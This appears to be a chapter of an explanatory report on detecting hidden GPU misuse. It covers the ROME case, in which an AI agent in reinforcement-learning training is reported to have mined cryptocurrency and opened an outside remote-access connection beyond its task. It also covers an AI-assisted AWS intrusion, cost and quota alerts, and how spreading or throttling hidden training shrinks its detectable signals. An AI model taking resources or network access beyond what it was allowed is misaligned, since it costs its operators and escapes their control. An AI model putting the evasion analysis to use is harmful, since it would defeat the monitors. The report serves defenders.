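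## The ROME agent: mining caught by a cloud firewall

A hot, busy GPU might alert the owner of a gaming PC to misuse, but it is normal on a server that trains AI models around the clock. The best-known case of GPU misuse on such servers involves ROME, an AI agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was developing in 2025. The team reports that an agent in training began mining cryptocurrency on its hardware without being asked to.

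The only first-hand account is a short passage in *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report on ROME whose lead author is Weixun Wang. The passage got little attention until March 2026, when Pluralis founder Alexander Long pointed it out on X and called it an "insane sequence of statements", according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

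### From the alarm to the agent

ROME is a language model with 30 billion parameters that does coding tasks by running commands and reading the results. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt, called an episode, takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions.

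Early one morning, the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to probe or reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptomining.

The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in. A break-in was a reasonable guess because Trend Micro, a security company, had earlier described several criminal groups that mined on hijacked Alibaba Cloud servers, using malware that tried to remove the servers' security program.

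But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs, which fits neither guess very well. A badly written rule should raise an alarm whenever the same routine traffic passes, and a criminal who has installed a miner usually wants it to run all the time.

The team then compared the alert times with the servers' telemetry and the records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. In the logs of those episodes, the team found the agent issuing the commands that led to the traffic.

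Matching times would be weak evidence without those logs. If 100 episodes are running at once and each spends 15% of its time executing code, the chance that none is executing code at a given moment is 0.85¹⁰⁰, or about one in 11 million, so practically any alert would coincide with some agent's activity. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. The team used the alert times to find which logs to read.

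In its investigation, the team found two kinds of misuse that it considered especially serious. The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and in one instance it had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team writes that neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

### What the account leaves out

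The passage doesn't give the amount mined, the currency, the number of GPUs or how long the mining lasted, and it doesn't make clear whether the agent earned anything. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) both describe an attempt. The team, however, writes that the mining took computing power away from training and raised costs. This implies that a miner ran, but the team published no logs or measurements to support it.

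It is also unclear how the agent got access to the GPUs. In the system the team describes, sandboxes run and test code, while separate programs use the GPUs to run and update the model. Each sandbox is also supposed to have its own network access limits. The team doesn't explain whether those limits were in force at the time or, if they were, how the agent got past them.

It also isn't certain that the agent was ROME. The passage refers only to "the agent" and appears in a section on preparing training data. The team also used other companies' models, including Claude, to generate training examples for ROME. However, the team says the behaviour occurred during reinforcement learning and mentions checking the records of those runs, so ROME or an earlier version of it is the most likely candidate.

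After the passage became widely known, sceptics suggested that an employee had mined the coins and blamed the agent, that an outsider had planted instructions for the agent to follow, or that the team had made the story up. The last seems least likely, because a team that wanted publicity would probably not have left the story in the middle of a technical report for two months.

Planted instructions or code are harder to rule out. The team built coding tasks from more than 20,000 public software repositories, any of which could have contained a malicious file or depended on a package with a hidden miner. If an agent installed such a package, the logs would show it issuing the command that led to the mining, even if it had no "intention" to mine. The team later built safety tests that included malicious files and vulnerable packages, so it clearly knew about this danger, but it doesn't say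 whether it checked for them in the original incident.

A miner has to give its pool an account or wallet address to get paid. The team mentions no address, but it could help show whether the agent was acting on its own. If the address belonged to an employee or a known criminal group, the agent probably wasn't. If the agent had created the wallet itself, the logs should contain a record of that.

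The agent's reasons are equally uncertain. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and The Block takes this to mean the agent apparently decided money and computing power would help it complete its tasks. The team presents no evidence of such reasoning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says it is unclear what triggered the behaviour and suggests the agent's training data may have included material on mining.

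Alibaba and the team did not immediately respond to questions from Axios or The Block. The wide later coverage adds little, because it all relies on the same passage. Even the entry in the OECD's incident database, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of news stories. The evidence is much better for a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on it.

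### Why the firewall noticed first

The team notes that its first warning did not come from the training curves, the graphs of a run's progress. Either the mining used too little computing power to change them visibly, or nobody connected a change in them with misuse.

GPU load would have been a poor sign of mining on these servers, because a GPU there can be fully busy or nearly idle during normal training. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts, which is inference, and updating the model. *Let It Flow* describes how demand for GPUs jumps just after each update, when many new episodes start, and then falls until only a few slow ones are left. The GPUs that do the updates work in short bursts and otherwise wait.

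A more sophisticated detector might still have caught the mining from GPU readings. A miner's steady load would look odd on a card whose load normally fluctuates, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a separate stage for distinguishing AI work from other workloads. Neither method would help much to detect hidden training on a cluster meant for training.

The mining was visible in network traffic because a miner has to keep communicating with its pool for as long as it earns money, and the messages are small but recognisable. A firewall can also be stricter with training servers than with home PCs, which contact new addresses all day, because a training server should need only a short list of addresses. And because Alibaba Cloud ran the firewall, its alerts didn't depend on readings from a machine that the agent might have tampered with.

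### If the agent had trained a model instead

Training on one server doesn't need an outside connection while it runs. The team's servers already had training software, a large model and plenty of data, so the agent wouldn't have had to download anything. The firewall might have had nothing to flag until the agent tried to send the finished model elsewhere.

Over a 1 Gbit/s connection, that transfer could take eight minutes for a model the size of ROME (60 GB at 2 bytes per parameter) and less than a second for the 70 MB of added parameters in the earlier LoRA example. Transfers of tens of gigabytes are also routine inside the cluster, because the training system copies the updated model to the GPUs that generate attempts for the same job. The destination is therefore a better sign than the volume, and even 70 MB going to an unknown outside address needs explaining. If the hidden run used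 several servers, an administrator could also look for heavy traffic between machines that had no approved job in common.

Without a firewall alert, the team would not have known which logs to read. Searching all of them for training commands would produce many false alarms, since the agent's tasks included data science, which can involve fitting a small model. The team would have to confirm from the logs that any training they found was unrelated to the assigned task.

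Job records are probably the best place to start. A shared cluster normally keeps a list of which job may use which GPUs and for how long, and an administrator can compare it with the programs running on each card. A program that matches no job is suspicious whether it is mining or training. This check fails if the hidden training runs inside an approved job, as it might if an agent started it from its own sandbox. The administrator would then need to know what each sandbox was using, which the team's sandbox software can report. A sandbox set up to fix a bug in a small program would rarely need to keep a GPU busy for hours.

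Timing is another clue, because the system can close or reset the sandboxes after each round of attempts, which can take hundreds of seconds to generate. This would hardly affect mining, but a training run would have to either keep running after its episode ended, with no task attached to it, or repeatedly save and reload its progress. If saving took 24 seconds, as in the earlier 1-billion-parameter example, and reloading took just as long, the two together would take up 16% of a five-minute episode.

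The saved files must also outlast the sandbox, so they have to go into storage that somebody can inspect. Their total size may not attract attention, because a full save of a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 360 GB and the smaller model's 12 GB would add only 3%. Checking who owns each set of files and whether it matches an approved training job would be more useful. For example, saves for a 1-billion-parameter model are out of place if every approved job trains a model 30 times that size.

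The authorised run would also slow down, by an amount that depends on which GPUs the hidden job took. If 64 GPUs share the work evenly and a hidden job takes four of them, a 10-minute step would take about 40 seconds longer. Nobody would notice this in a single step if step times normally vary by about a minute. Averaging over 21 steps reduces the random variation to about 13 seconds, which makes a 40-second delay hard to dismiss as chance. Those 21 steps would take less than four hours. The team would still need to rule out innocent reasons for the delay, such as the agent's attempts becoming longer.

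Even a small theft can cause a long delay when GPUs work in lockstep. If all 64 cards have to finish each step together and a hidden job halves the speed of one, the other 63 wait for it and every step takes up to twice as long, even though the hidden job uses less than 1% of the cluster's computing power. The hidden job might also crash the authorised run by taking VRAM that the run needs. Engineers would quickly investigate a crash or a halved speed, but they would probably suspect a faulty card first, much as the ROME team first suspected a misconfigured firewall.

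## The November 2025 AWS break-in: GPU rental, billing and account alarms

The agent in the ROME case misused GPUs that its developers already had. Someone who takes over a cloud account can also rent new ones and leave the owner to pay. The cloud provider logs every rental request and charges for the machine, so the account's records can reveal an intruder even if nobody can see what the machine is computing.

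A break-in on 28 November 2025 to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, left a detailed set of such records. Brucato and Clark (2026) describe the incident in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, written for Sysdig, the cloud security company that observed it.

### Eight GPUs for five minutes

The intruder first used the account to run commercial AI models, including several versions of Claude, and then turned to GPUs. They searched AWS for machine images (ready-made copies of an operating system and its software) with "Deep Learning" and "Ubuntu" in the name, and got more than 1,300 results. They created a login key called "stevan-gpu-key" and a network rule that let anyone on the internet connect.

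The intruder then requested a p5.48xlarge, a machine with eight H100 GPUs, five times, but AWS had too little capacity each time. They settled for a p4d.24xlarge, which has eight older A100s, with a 2 TB storage volume, and shut it down five minutes later. Brucato and Clark don't know why it ran so briefly or what the intruder wanted it for, but they consider both training and reselling the computing power possible.

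Most of the evidence for training comes from a script the intruder stored in the account. The script would rent a machine of the same type, install standard training software, download a saved model if there was one, and start training something labelled "transformer-12b" on all eight GPUs.

If the label means 12 billion parameters, the hardware was a sensible choice. Full training at 16 bytes per parameter takes 192 GB, and each of these A100s has only 40 GB. But the script installs DeepSpeed, software that can split those 192 GB across several cards, as *ZeRO* describes. With eight cards, each holds 24 GB and has 16 GB left for activations.

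The script couldn't have trained anything as written, though. It tries to download the training program from a code repository under the name of the AI company Anthropic, but that repository doesn't exist. Brucato and Clark take this as a sign that a language model wrote the script and made up the address. The training command also points to a data folder that the script never fills. The machine would have installed its software, failed to start training and then sat idle at full price until someone connected to it and started a job.

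It isn't clear whether this script started the machine that ran for five minutes. If it did, downloading and installing several gigabytes of software probably took much of that time. A detector that recognises training from GPU readings, like Rahman and Tajdari's, would have had little or no training to recognise.

Some details fit resale at least as well. The script ends by saving the machine's address, GPU specifications and hourly price to a file, which is roughly what a customer would want to know. This is weak evidence, because language models often add such summaries without being asked. The intruder had also just used the account's AI models, and criminals resell access to those too.

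A thief who did want to train a model would have needed more than a few days. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 72 billion per token for a 12-billion-parameter model. Eight A100s can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that rate, the run would process about 14,000 tokens per second, or 36 billion in 30 days. Pluralis-8B, a smaller model, was trained on 500 billion tokens. A month on this machine would be far too short to train a good 12-billion-parameter model from scratch, but more than enough to adapt an existing one.

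### The signs in the order they appeared

Most of the signs in the account's records appeared before any GPU had started.

| Order | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for deep-learning machine images | A developer starting an AI project |
| 2 | New login key | A new employee or a new machine |
| 3 | Network rule open to the whole internet | A careless test |
| 4 | Five failed requests for an eight-H100 machine | A team that is short of GPUs |
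| 5 | Launch of an eight-A100 machine | A planned training run |
| 6 | 2 TB of storage | A large dataset |
| 7 | A charge on the bill | Any of the above |

Any one of these events could be innocent, and companies that work with AI see most of them every week. The events are much more suspicious when they all come from one user in quick succession, especially if nobody in the account has ever rented that type of GPU.

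The failed requests cost nothing, so an owner who checks only the bill would not learn that somebody had tried five times to rent one of the most powerful machines AWS offers. The account's activity log records both failed and successful requests.

The log is also harder to falsify than GPU readings, because AWS records each request on its own systems, not on the rented machine. An intruder with administrator rights might still switch off the company's copy of the log, so keeping a copy in a separate account is safer.

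### What the machine cost

Brucato and Clark give the price of the eight-A100 machine as $32.77 an hour, as does the script, but that figure was out of date. According to AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025), the price fell by 33% on 1 June 2025, almost six months before the break-in. Vantage's price-tracking page *p4d.24xlarge* lists the machine at $21.96 an hour. If a language model wrote the script, it may have learned the price before the cut.

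| Running time | At $32.77 an hour | At $21.96 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $2.73 | $1.83 |
| 1 day | $786 | $527 |
| 30 days | about $23,600 | about $15,800 |

Over a month, the rental charge would be a far clearer sign of a hijacking than anything a home user would get. The hijacked gaming PC in the earlier example added $59 to the electricity bill in 30 days, and the cloud machine would cost about 270 times as much. But after five minutes, the charge would be smaller than the normal daily variation in almost any company's cloud bill.

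### How late a cost alert arrives

Cloud providers' automatic alerts for unusual spending depend on billing data, which takes time to process. According to AWS's documentation, its Cost Anomaly Detection service runs about three times a day on data that can be up to 24 hours old. The service can therefore take a day to detect a new expense, by which time the eight-A100 machine would have cost $527.

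AWS had improved this service a week before the break-in. The service used to compare an unfinished calendar day with the totals for complete days, which delayed its detection of sudden increases. Since 21 November 2025, it has compared the most recent 24 hours with equivalent periods from previous days (AWS, 2025).

The delay is longer on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. It checks each day's costs for anomalies 36 hours after the day ends, according to Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*. A machine started just after midnight could run for 60 hours before the check, costing about $1,320 at the same hourly price.

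AWS Cost Anomaly Detection needs ten days of history on a service new to the account before it can flag unusual spending there. If the owner had never rented machines from AWS before, the intruder's GPUs could run up about $5,270 in that time without triggering a Cost Anomaly Detection alert.

The service also doesn't cover other companies' products sold through AWS, including Claude, so the intruder's use of Claude would not have triggered a cost-anomaly alert, however much it cost. AWS recommends its separate budget tool for those charges. A budget alert compares spending with an amount the owner chooses, so it also works without any spending history. For an account that normally spends $200 a month, an alert at $300 would be an easy precaution.

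A $1.83 charge probably wouldn't trigger any of these tools. If somebody shuts the machine down after five minutes, the owner has to check the activity log to find out that it ran.

### Quotas

A quota can block the rental entirely. AWS limits how many virtual processors (vCPUs) an account can use at once, with separate limits for each broad type of machine and each Region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default limit of zero for P machines, the type involved in this case, and for the smaller G machines, which also have GPUs. That page covers AWS's separate European cloud, but a TU Delft guide for its researchers also shows a limit of zero for G machines.

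The eight-A100 machine has 96 vCPUs. The intruder started one, so the account's limit for P machines in that Region must have been at least 96 vCPUs. Brucato and Clark don't mention the intruder asking AWS to raise it. Probably either the owner had asked for a higher limit or AWS had raised it automatically, as it does when an account's usage grows.

If an account's GPU limit was still zero, the intruder would have had to ask AWS to raise it. TU Delft tells its researchers that this usually takes less than a working day. The request is a small barrier, but it creates another record for the owner to find before any GPU starts running.

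Quotas give less protection to companies that do use GPUs. AWS advises customers to request a limit 10–30% above the vCPUs they use and plan to use. For a company with ten of these eight-A100 machines, that leaves 96 to 288 spare vCPUs, enough for an intruder to rent one to three more. The company could lower its limit between projects or set an alarm for when usage gets close to it, and either would work faster than a cost alert.

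Brucato and Clark also point out that a company can set a rule that blocks unapproved machine types in all its accounts. This is an excellent defence for a business that never needs machines with eight A100s, but the rule won't block those machines at a company that has already approved them.

### What the mining alarms would catch

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a large cryptocurrency mining campaign that began in the same month, on 2 November 2025. An intruder used stolen login details to break into many customers' accounts and had miners running within ten minutes of each break-in.

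These miners rented machines very differently from the Sysdig intruder. They checked each account's quotas and tried to use all the capacity they allowed. They set up 14 groups of machines, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. Some groups were for GPU machines, including the p4d type, and others were for machines with ordinary processors. In some accounts, the miners also created more than 50 clusters for running programs in containers.

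A miner can earn something from almost any machine, so 280 mediocre ones are suitable for mining. Someone training a large model would rather have a few powerful machines with fast connections between them. The groups of GPU machines used AWS's discounted "spot" rentals, which AWS can take back at short notice. That does little harm to a miner, but someone training a model would have to save their progress often.

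A sudden request for hundreds of assorted machines is therefore a better sign of mining than of training. An owner who watches only for that pattern could miss a single eight-GPU machine, even though it costs more than $500 a day.

AWS's security service, GuardDuty, detected the internet addresses of mining pools used in the campaign. On accounts with an optional monitoring feature, it could also detect mining programs as they ran. It flagged the use of stolen login details from an unusual place and requests that were unusual for the account. It then combined these signals into one critical alert.

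Hidden training wouldn't set off the alarms for mining pool addresses and mining programs. The alarms for unusual account behaviour would work as well as they do for mining, since they don't depend on what the rented machines compute.

Google's mining alarms have the same limitation. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes one alarm that searches a machine's memory for patterns typical of mining, such as the constants used in mining calculations, and another that looks for matches with known mining software. A training program contains no mining constants, and a search for common training software would flag a huge number of paying customers.

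These memory scans can be much faster than a cost alert. Google Cloud scans each machine as soon as a customer creates it and then every 30 minutes. But a machine that ran for only five minutes would probably get just one scan, before the customer had installed anything.

MITRE's *Multi-Platform Behavioral Detection for Compute Hijacking* (2025) shows how closely defenders associate stolen computing power with cryptocurrency mining. MITRE is a non-profit, and security teams widely use its catalogue of attack techniques. Its advice for Windows, Linux, Mac and container systems mostly covers connections to mining pools and long-running programs with heavy processor use, with miners as the main example. For cloud accounts, MITRE recommends looking for more general signs that could also reveal hidden training, such as new machines in Regions the account doesn't normally use, bursts of demanding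 jobs on spot machines, and sudden jumps in usage.

Defenders have good reason to concentrate on mining, because most known intruders use stolen machines for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds* gives an example from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). In December 2025, several groups were installing mining software through a flaw called React2Shell within 48 hours of its disclosure.

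Intruders also mine cryptocurrency on systems that would be well suited to AI work. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. The intruders stole login details and mined cryptocurrency.

### When a training bill looks normal

A hidden machine stands out more in an account that normally spends little. A small business that pays $50 a day for cloud services would see its daily costs rise more than tenfold if an intruder ran the eight-A100 machine around the clock, and any reasonable alert should catch that increase.

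Suppose a company already rents ten of these machines to train models, at $5,270 a day. A hidden eleventh adds $527 a day, or 10%. If the company's daily spending normally varies by about 15%, or $790, the increase on a single day is within the normal variation. Averaging over nine days shrinks the random variation to about $263, half the size of the increase, but by then the hidden machine has cost about $4,700.

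Even this calculation holds only if the company's normal spending stays the same. A company that trains AI models is often expanding, and an alert that went off whenever spending grew would soon become a nuisance. AWS's service therefore allows for natural growth and seasonal changes, and Microsoft's bases its forecast on the previous 60 days. If a hidden machine runs long enough, its cost becomes part of the forecast.

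An intruder could also run the training on a machine that the company already rents. If that machine would otherwise have been running idle, the bill stays the same, because AWS charges for the time a machine is running whether or not its GPUs are busy. The owner would have to notice that an idle machine had become busy or that a legitimate job had slowed down.

The provider can't do much better, because even with a perfect classifier it would learn only that this customer's GPUs are training a model, as they normally do.

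The most useful check is therefore to match every machine with a person and a project. Many companies label their rented machines for accounting, and a machine with no label, or with a label for a project that has ended, needs explaining. A machine's location can also be suspicious, such as eight A100s in Seoul when the company does all its training in Ireland.

### Training spread over many accounts

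An intruder with access to many accounts could divide the training among them, so that no single bill rises as much. Researchers have studied this problem mainly because a developer could split up a large training run to avoid the reporting that some laws and proposals require for runs above a certain size. This is known as compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report to the authorities.

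*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. Each company would have to recognise when one customer was posing as several. Companies could also share information to find customers who bought computing power from several providers at once. The proposal acknowledges that shell companies could conceal who was behind an account.

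Seferis and Fist (2026) turn this idea into a procedure in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They note that cloud providers already record which machines a customer rents, for how long, and how much data those machines exchange. The procedure doesn't need the customer's code or training data, which providers don't record because doing so would violate the customer's privacy.

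The provider first sorts each job by the number of operations it could perform, its speed, and the bandwidth between its machines. It treats jobs that exceed the thresholds for all three as training and those that exceed only one or two as potential training, and it ignores the rest.

The provider then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that could be parts of one training run. These are jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. Somebody investigates the customer if the combined total passes the reporting threshold, or if the jobs together are fast enough to train a leading model within about three or four years. A model from a slower run would be out of date by the time it was finished.

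Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't defeat this procedure by adding fake activity to disguise training, because that doesn't reduce the computation the training needs. They say the procedure would fail in one case, when the parts of a run exchange almost no data. For example, a developer might train several specialised parts of a model separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have done this with small models, but Seferis and Fist doubt it would work for the largest ones.

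Their argument is fairly convincing for the problem they set out to solve, but much less helpful against hijacked accounts, partly because the thresholds are so high. For a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, they suggest counting individual jobs of about 10²⁴ operations or more. Even at top speed, the eight-A100 machine would perform only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. An intruder would need about 155 such machines to reach 10²⁴ in that time, at a cost of about $2.4 million.

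A provider could lower the threshold to 10²¹, which the machine would pass in less than five days, but every legitimate customer who kept a similar machine busy for a week would pass it too. Seferis and Fist can accept many false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, which leaves few customers to investigate. That reasoning fails when the threshold is low enough to catch a single stolen machine, because many more customers would pass it.

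The procedure also adds up jobs by customer, so it wouldn't count jobs on hijacked accounts together if the accounts belong to different customers. Stricter identity checks wouldn't connect these accounts, because each has a real owner who has passed the check and knows nothing about the others. The provider would need some other link, such as data passing between accounts whose owners do no business with each other.

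The size of the model would heavily affect how visible that data is. The table shows how much data each machine would send per exchange, calculated with the formula from the first section for eight machines that each have a full copy of the parameters they are training.

| What the machines train | Size of gradients | Each machine sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB | 3.5 TB |
| 12 billion parameters | 24 GB | 42 GB |
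| 35 million added parameters (LoRA) | 70 MB | about 120 MB |

Seferis and Fist point out that even if a large run exchanged 1,000 times less data than usual, the traffic would still be considerable and would recur at regular intervals. That is probably right for a model with a trillion parameters. An exchange of 120 MB would not stand out in a typical company's traffic. The 42 GB exchange would stand out on a small company's account, but not on one that streams video or backs up databases.

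Regular timing is also a less reliable sign than it sounds. Kryś and colleagues note that machines can delay an exchange by several training steps, which would obscure the pattern. In 2025, they also thought work on identity checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up with the risk. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers of much larger runs could avoid the registration and monitoring rules meant for large computing clusters by spreading out their hardware.

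Rahman and Tajdari also argue that the whole defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work, because each provider has to recognise the training on its own machines before anyone can add up the parts. This criticism applies only partly to Seferis and Fist's procedure, which uses thresholds for computation, speed and bandwidth. A disguised job that exceeds one of them still counts as potentially training. For jobs far below the thresholds, however, a provider would need a good classifier, so the criticism applies in full.

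All of this is easier within one cloud company, which can see both ends of a transfer between two of its customers. When the accounts are with different companies, the companies would have to compare records, which raises privacy and competition-law problems even if they are willing to do it.

A better way to connect hijacked accounts may be to look for similar techniques across different customers' accounts. AWS's engineers discovered the November mining campaign this way, without needing to know who was responsible. Someone who trains models on many stolen accounts would probably use the same scripts on all of them, and might leave the same names behind. If a key called "stevan-gpu-key" appeared on 20 unrelated accounts in one week, the provider would have a strong reason to look at all 20. Internet addresses would be less reliable for connecting accounts, because the Sysdig intruder used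 a tool that changed the address for each request.

Dividing the work among more accounts also gives more owners a chance to notice it, and for most of them any rented GPU is unusual. If each of 20 owners independently had a 30% chance of spotting the unfamiliar machine within a month, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of them would. That owner could shut down only their own part of the run, but their report would give the provider the names, scripts and addresses to search for on the other accounts.

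## What throttling costs in training throughput

Dividing a hidden run among many machines gives each owner less to notice, and so does slowing each machine down. An intruder can limit the graphics card's power or train only part of the time, so the machine uses less electricity per day and makes less noise. The training then takes longer, and a run shared by many machines often loses more speed than the slowdown on any one of them would suggest.

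### Five factors

The speed of a shared run is roughly a product:

training throughput = number of machines × full-speed rate × duty cycle × speed kept under the power limit × synchronisation efficiency

The full-speed rate is how many tokens per second one machine could process alone at full power. The duty cycle is the fraction of time it works. The fourth factor is the share of full speed it keeps under a power limit, and the fifth is the share of the work that remains after losses from machines waiting for each other and combining their results.

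The factors multiply, so several modest losses combine into a large one. Suppose 20 machines can each process 1,000 tokens per second. If they work half the time, keep 80% of their speed under a power limit and lose 30% to synchronisation, the run processes 20 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5,600 tokens per second. That is 28% of the 20,000 they could process without these losses. The formula slightly overestimates throughput because it treats the factors as independent, when machines that keep stopping are also harder to synchronise.

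Pluralis-8B, the model trained partly on volunteers' GPUs, is a realistic starting point. Pluralis reports a total of 531.8 billion tokens, which averages about 154,000 per second over 40 days, with about 100 GPUs working at any one time. The rounder figure of 500 billion gives 145,000 per second. Both averages are below the steady rate of 170,000 per second because the run started slowly and twice slowed down temporarily.

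If all of those GPUs had worked only a quarter of the time, the run would have processed about 38,500 tokens per second and taken 160 days. It would have needed about 400 GPUs throttled this way to finish in 40 days. These estimates assume that running slower or adding GPUs doesn't reduce throughput in any other way.

### Limiting the power

A moderate power limit reduces a chip's power use by a larger percentage than its speed. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, so its power use rises faster than its speed. The limit first removes the highest clock speeds, where each increase in speed takes the most extra power.

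*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), a study from a computing centre in Erlangen, Germany, reports how fast an 8-billion-parameter language model trains at different power limits. The table shows each speed as a share of the speed at 700 W.

| Power limit | Share of the full limit | Speed kept, H100 | Speed kept, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 W | 57% | 82% | 65% |
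| 200 W | 29% | 32% | 26% |

(The study lists 30,271 tokens per second for one H100 at 700 W. That is more arithmetic than the chip can do, so the figure probably covers all four cards in the server. The shares are the same either way.)

With its power limit cut by 43% to 400 W, the H100 ran 18% slower. If it drew as much power as the limit allowed, it used about 30% less energy per token. The H200 lost more speed at the same limit, probably because its memory is twice as fast. Even at full power, the H100 seems to have spent part of its time waiting for data, so slowing its calculations mattered less.

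At a 200 W limit, the advantage had almost disappeared, and the H200 kept a slightly smaller share of its speed than of its power. A card uses some power whatever it does, for example to run its memory, so a very low limit leaves little for calculation.

Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested many more kinds of training in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* to find out how far data centres could cut their electricity use when the grid is under strain. They ran 25 training set-ups on H200 cards at power limits from 200 to 700 W and divided the percentage cut in power by the percentage loss of speed. A ratio of 1 means that power and speed fall by the same percentage, and a higher ratio means that speed falls by less than power.

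The average ratio was above 1 in all 25 set-ups, ranging from 1.10 to 2.67. For ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was 1.27. For LoRA training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it was 2.10. At those medians, a 25% cut in power would reduce training speed by about 20% for the ordinary models and 12% for the mixture-of-experts models.

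Colangelo and colleagues also found that the H200 stays within its limit by slowing its processing units' clock while leaving the memory clock almost unchanged. This explains the difference, because training that spends more of its time moving data loses less throughput. A smaller set of tests on H100s gave similar ratios.

Speed doesn't always fall gradually as the power limit is lowered, so a result at one limit is a poor guide to the next one down. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a language model answering one request at a time ran just as fast at 400 W as at 600 W, but about three times slower at 300 W. The test measured inference rather than training, and the slowdown was much less severe when the same cards served several requests per second.

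All these tests used server or workstation cards, and they mostly measured only the GPU's power. On a home PC, the percentage saving at the wall is smaller because the rest of the computer keeps drawing power. For the RTX 5080 desktop that Rahman and Tajdari measured, their formula predicts 367 W at the wall when the card draws 300 W and 270 W when it draws 200 W. Cutting the card's power by a third therefore lowers the reading on a smart plug by only about a quarter.

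### Running part of the time

Lowering a card's duty cycle slows training proportionally, so a card that works half the time does half the training. Pausing an H100 often enough to cut its average power from 700 W to 400 W would slow training by 43% if the card drew no power while paused, compared with 18% under a power limit. A paused card still draws some power, so the actual loss would be greater.

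Long pauses lose especially large amounts of training time when the other machines keep training, because the paused machine then has to catch up. A contributor's machine that rejoined the Pluralis-8B run usually needed nearly seven hours to do so. If the whole run had gone at a quarter of its speed, catching up would have taken almost 28 hours, too long for a PC available only at night to finish in one session.

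### What the other machines lose

When machines work in lockstep, the slowest one limits the speed of all the others. Agora, the software behind Pluralis-8B, avoids this by sending more text to faster machines.

Avraham and colleagues tested how much unevenness this arrangement could tolerate. They trained a smaller model of about 1 billion parameters on L40S cards in four stages. In each middle stage, eight machines stayed throughout and up to eight others joined over slower connections. The newcomers therefore processed about a half, a quarter or a tenth as much text as the busiest machine. The model learned about as well as it did when all the machines were equal and none left.

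The test measured the quality of learning, but a slow machine still does very little work. Eight machines at full speed and eight at a tenth of full speed together do the work of 8.8 full-speed machines. The test also kept at least half the machines in each stage on good connections, so it is weaker evidence about a hidden run in which every machine is slow.

A few slower machines in the middle stages of Pluralis-8B might have made little difference to training speed. Every piece of text has to pass through every stage, so the slowest stage limits training speed, and that was the last one, which ran on Pluralis' own hardware. The middle stages had more machines than they needed, and their GPUs were busy only 42% to 50% of the time. Someone checking a contributor's GPU load would therefore have seen a GPU about half busy even without throttling.

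Missing the exchanges between machines does more damage than working slowly. Machines with copies of the same stage drift apart unless they average their parameters regularly. In a second experiment, Avraham and colleagues made some machines fail to complete these averaging rounds. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected machines were completing them, then recovered after the faulty machines had gone. With 16 copies of a stage, two machines can miss a round before participation falls below 85%, but three can't. (The 85% comes from a single run of a small model, so it is only a rough guide.)

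Agora therefore makes a machine leave if it fails two out of any three consecutive rounds. With a round about every 17 minutes, a hijacked PC that missed one round in ten at random would last an average of 17 hours before it had to leave. Rejoining would then take nearly seven hours, so the PC would lose almost 30% of its time.

Using four times as many machines instead would mean keeping about 60 copies of each middle stage in agreement, compared with 15 in Pluralis-8B. Pluralis could have sped up its run by adding machines to the last stage, but it kept that stage at 16 because it expected more copies to drift further apart and slow learning by more than the extra speed would make up for. With 400 GPUs at a quarter of the duty cycle, the run would probably have taken longer than 40 days to produce an equally good model.

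### Signs that shrink and signs that don't

The table compares a machine at full speed with the same machine at a quarter of the duty cycle, doing the same amount of training. The electricity figures are for the 450 W gaming PC from the earlier example and exclude electricity used while paused. The traffic figures are for an average Pluralis-8B contributor.

| Sign | Full speed, 40 days | Quarter speed, 160 days |
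|---|---|---|
| Electricity per day | 10.8 kWh | 2.7 kWh |
| Electricity over the whole run | 432 kWh | 432 kWh |
| Upload per day | 209 GB | 52 GB |
| Upload over the whole run | 8.4 TB | 8.4 TB |
| Size of each averaging exchange | 181 MB | 181 MB |
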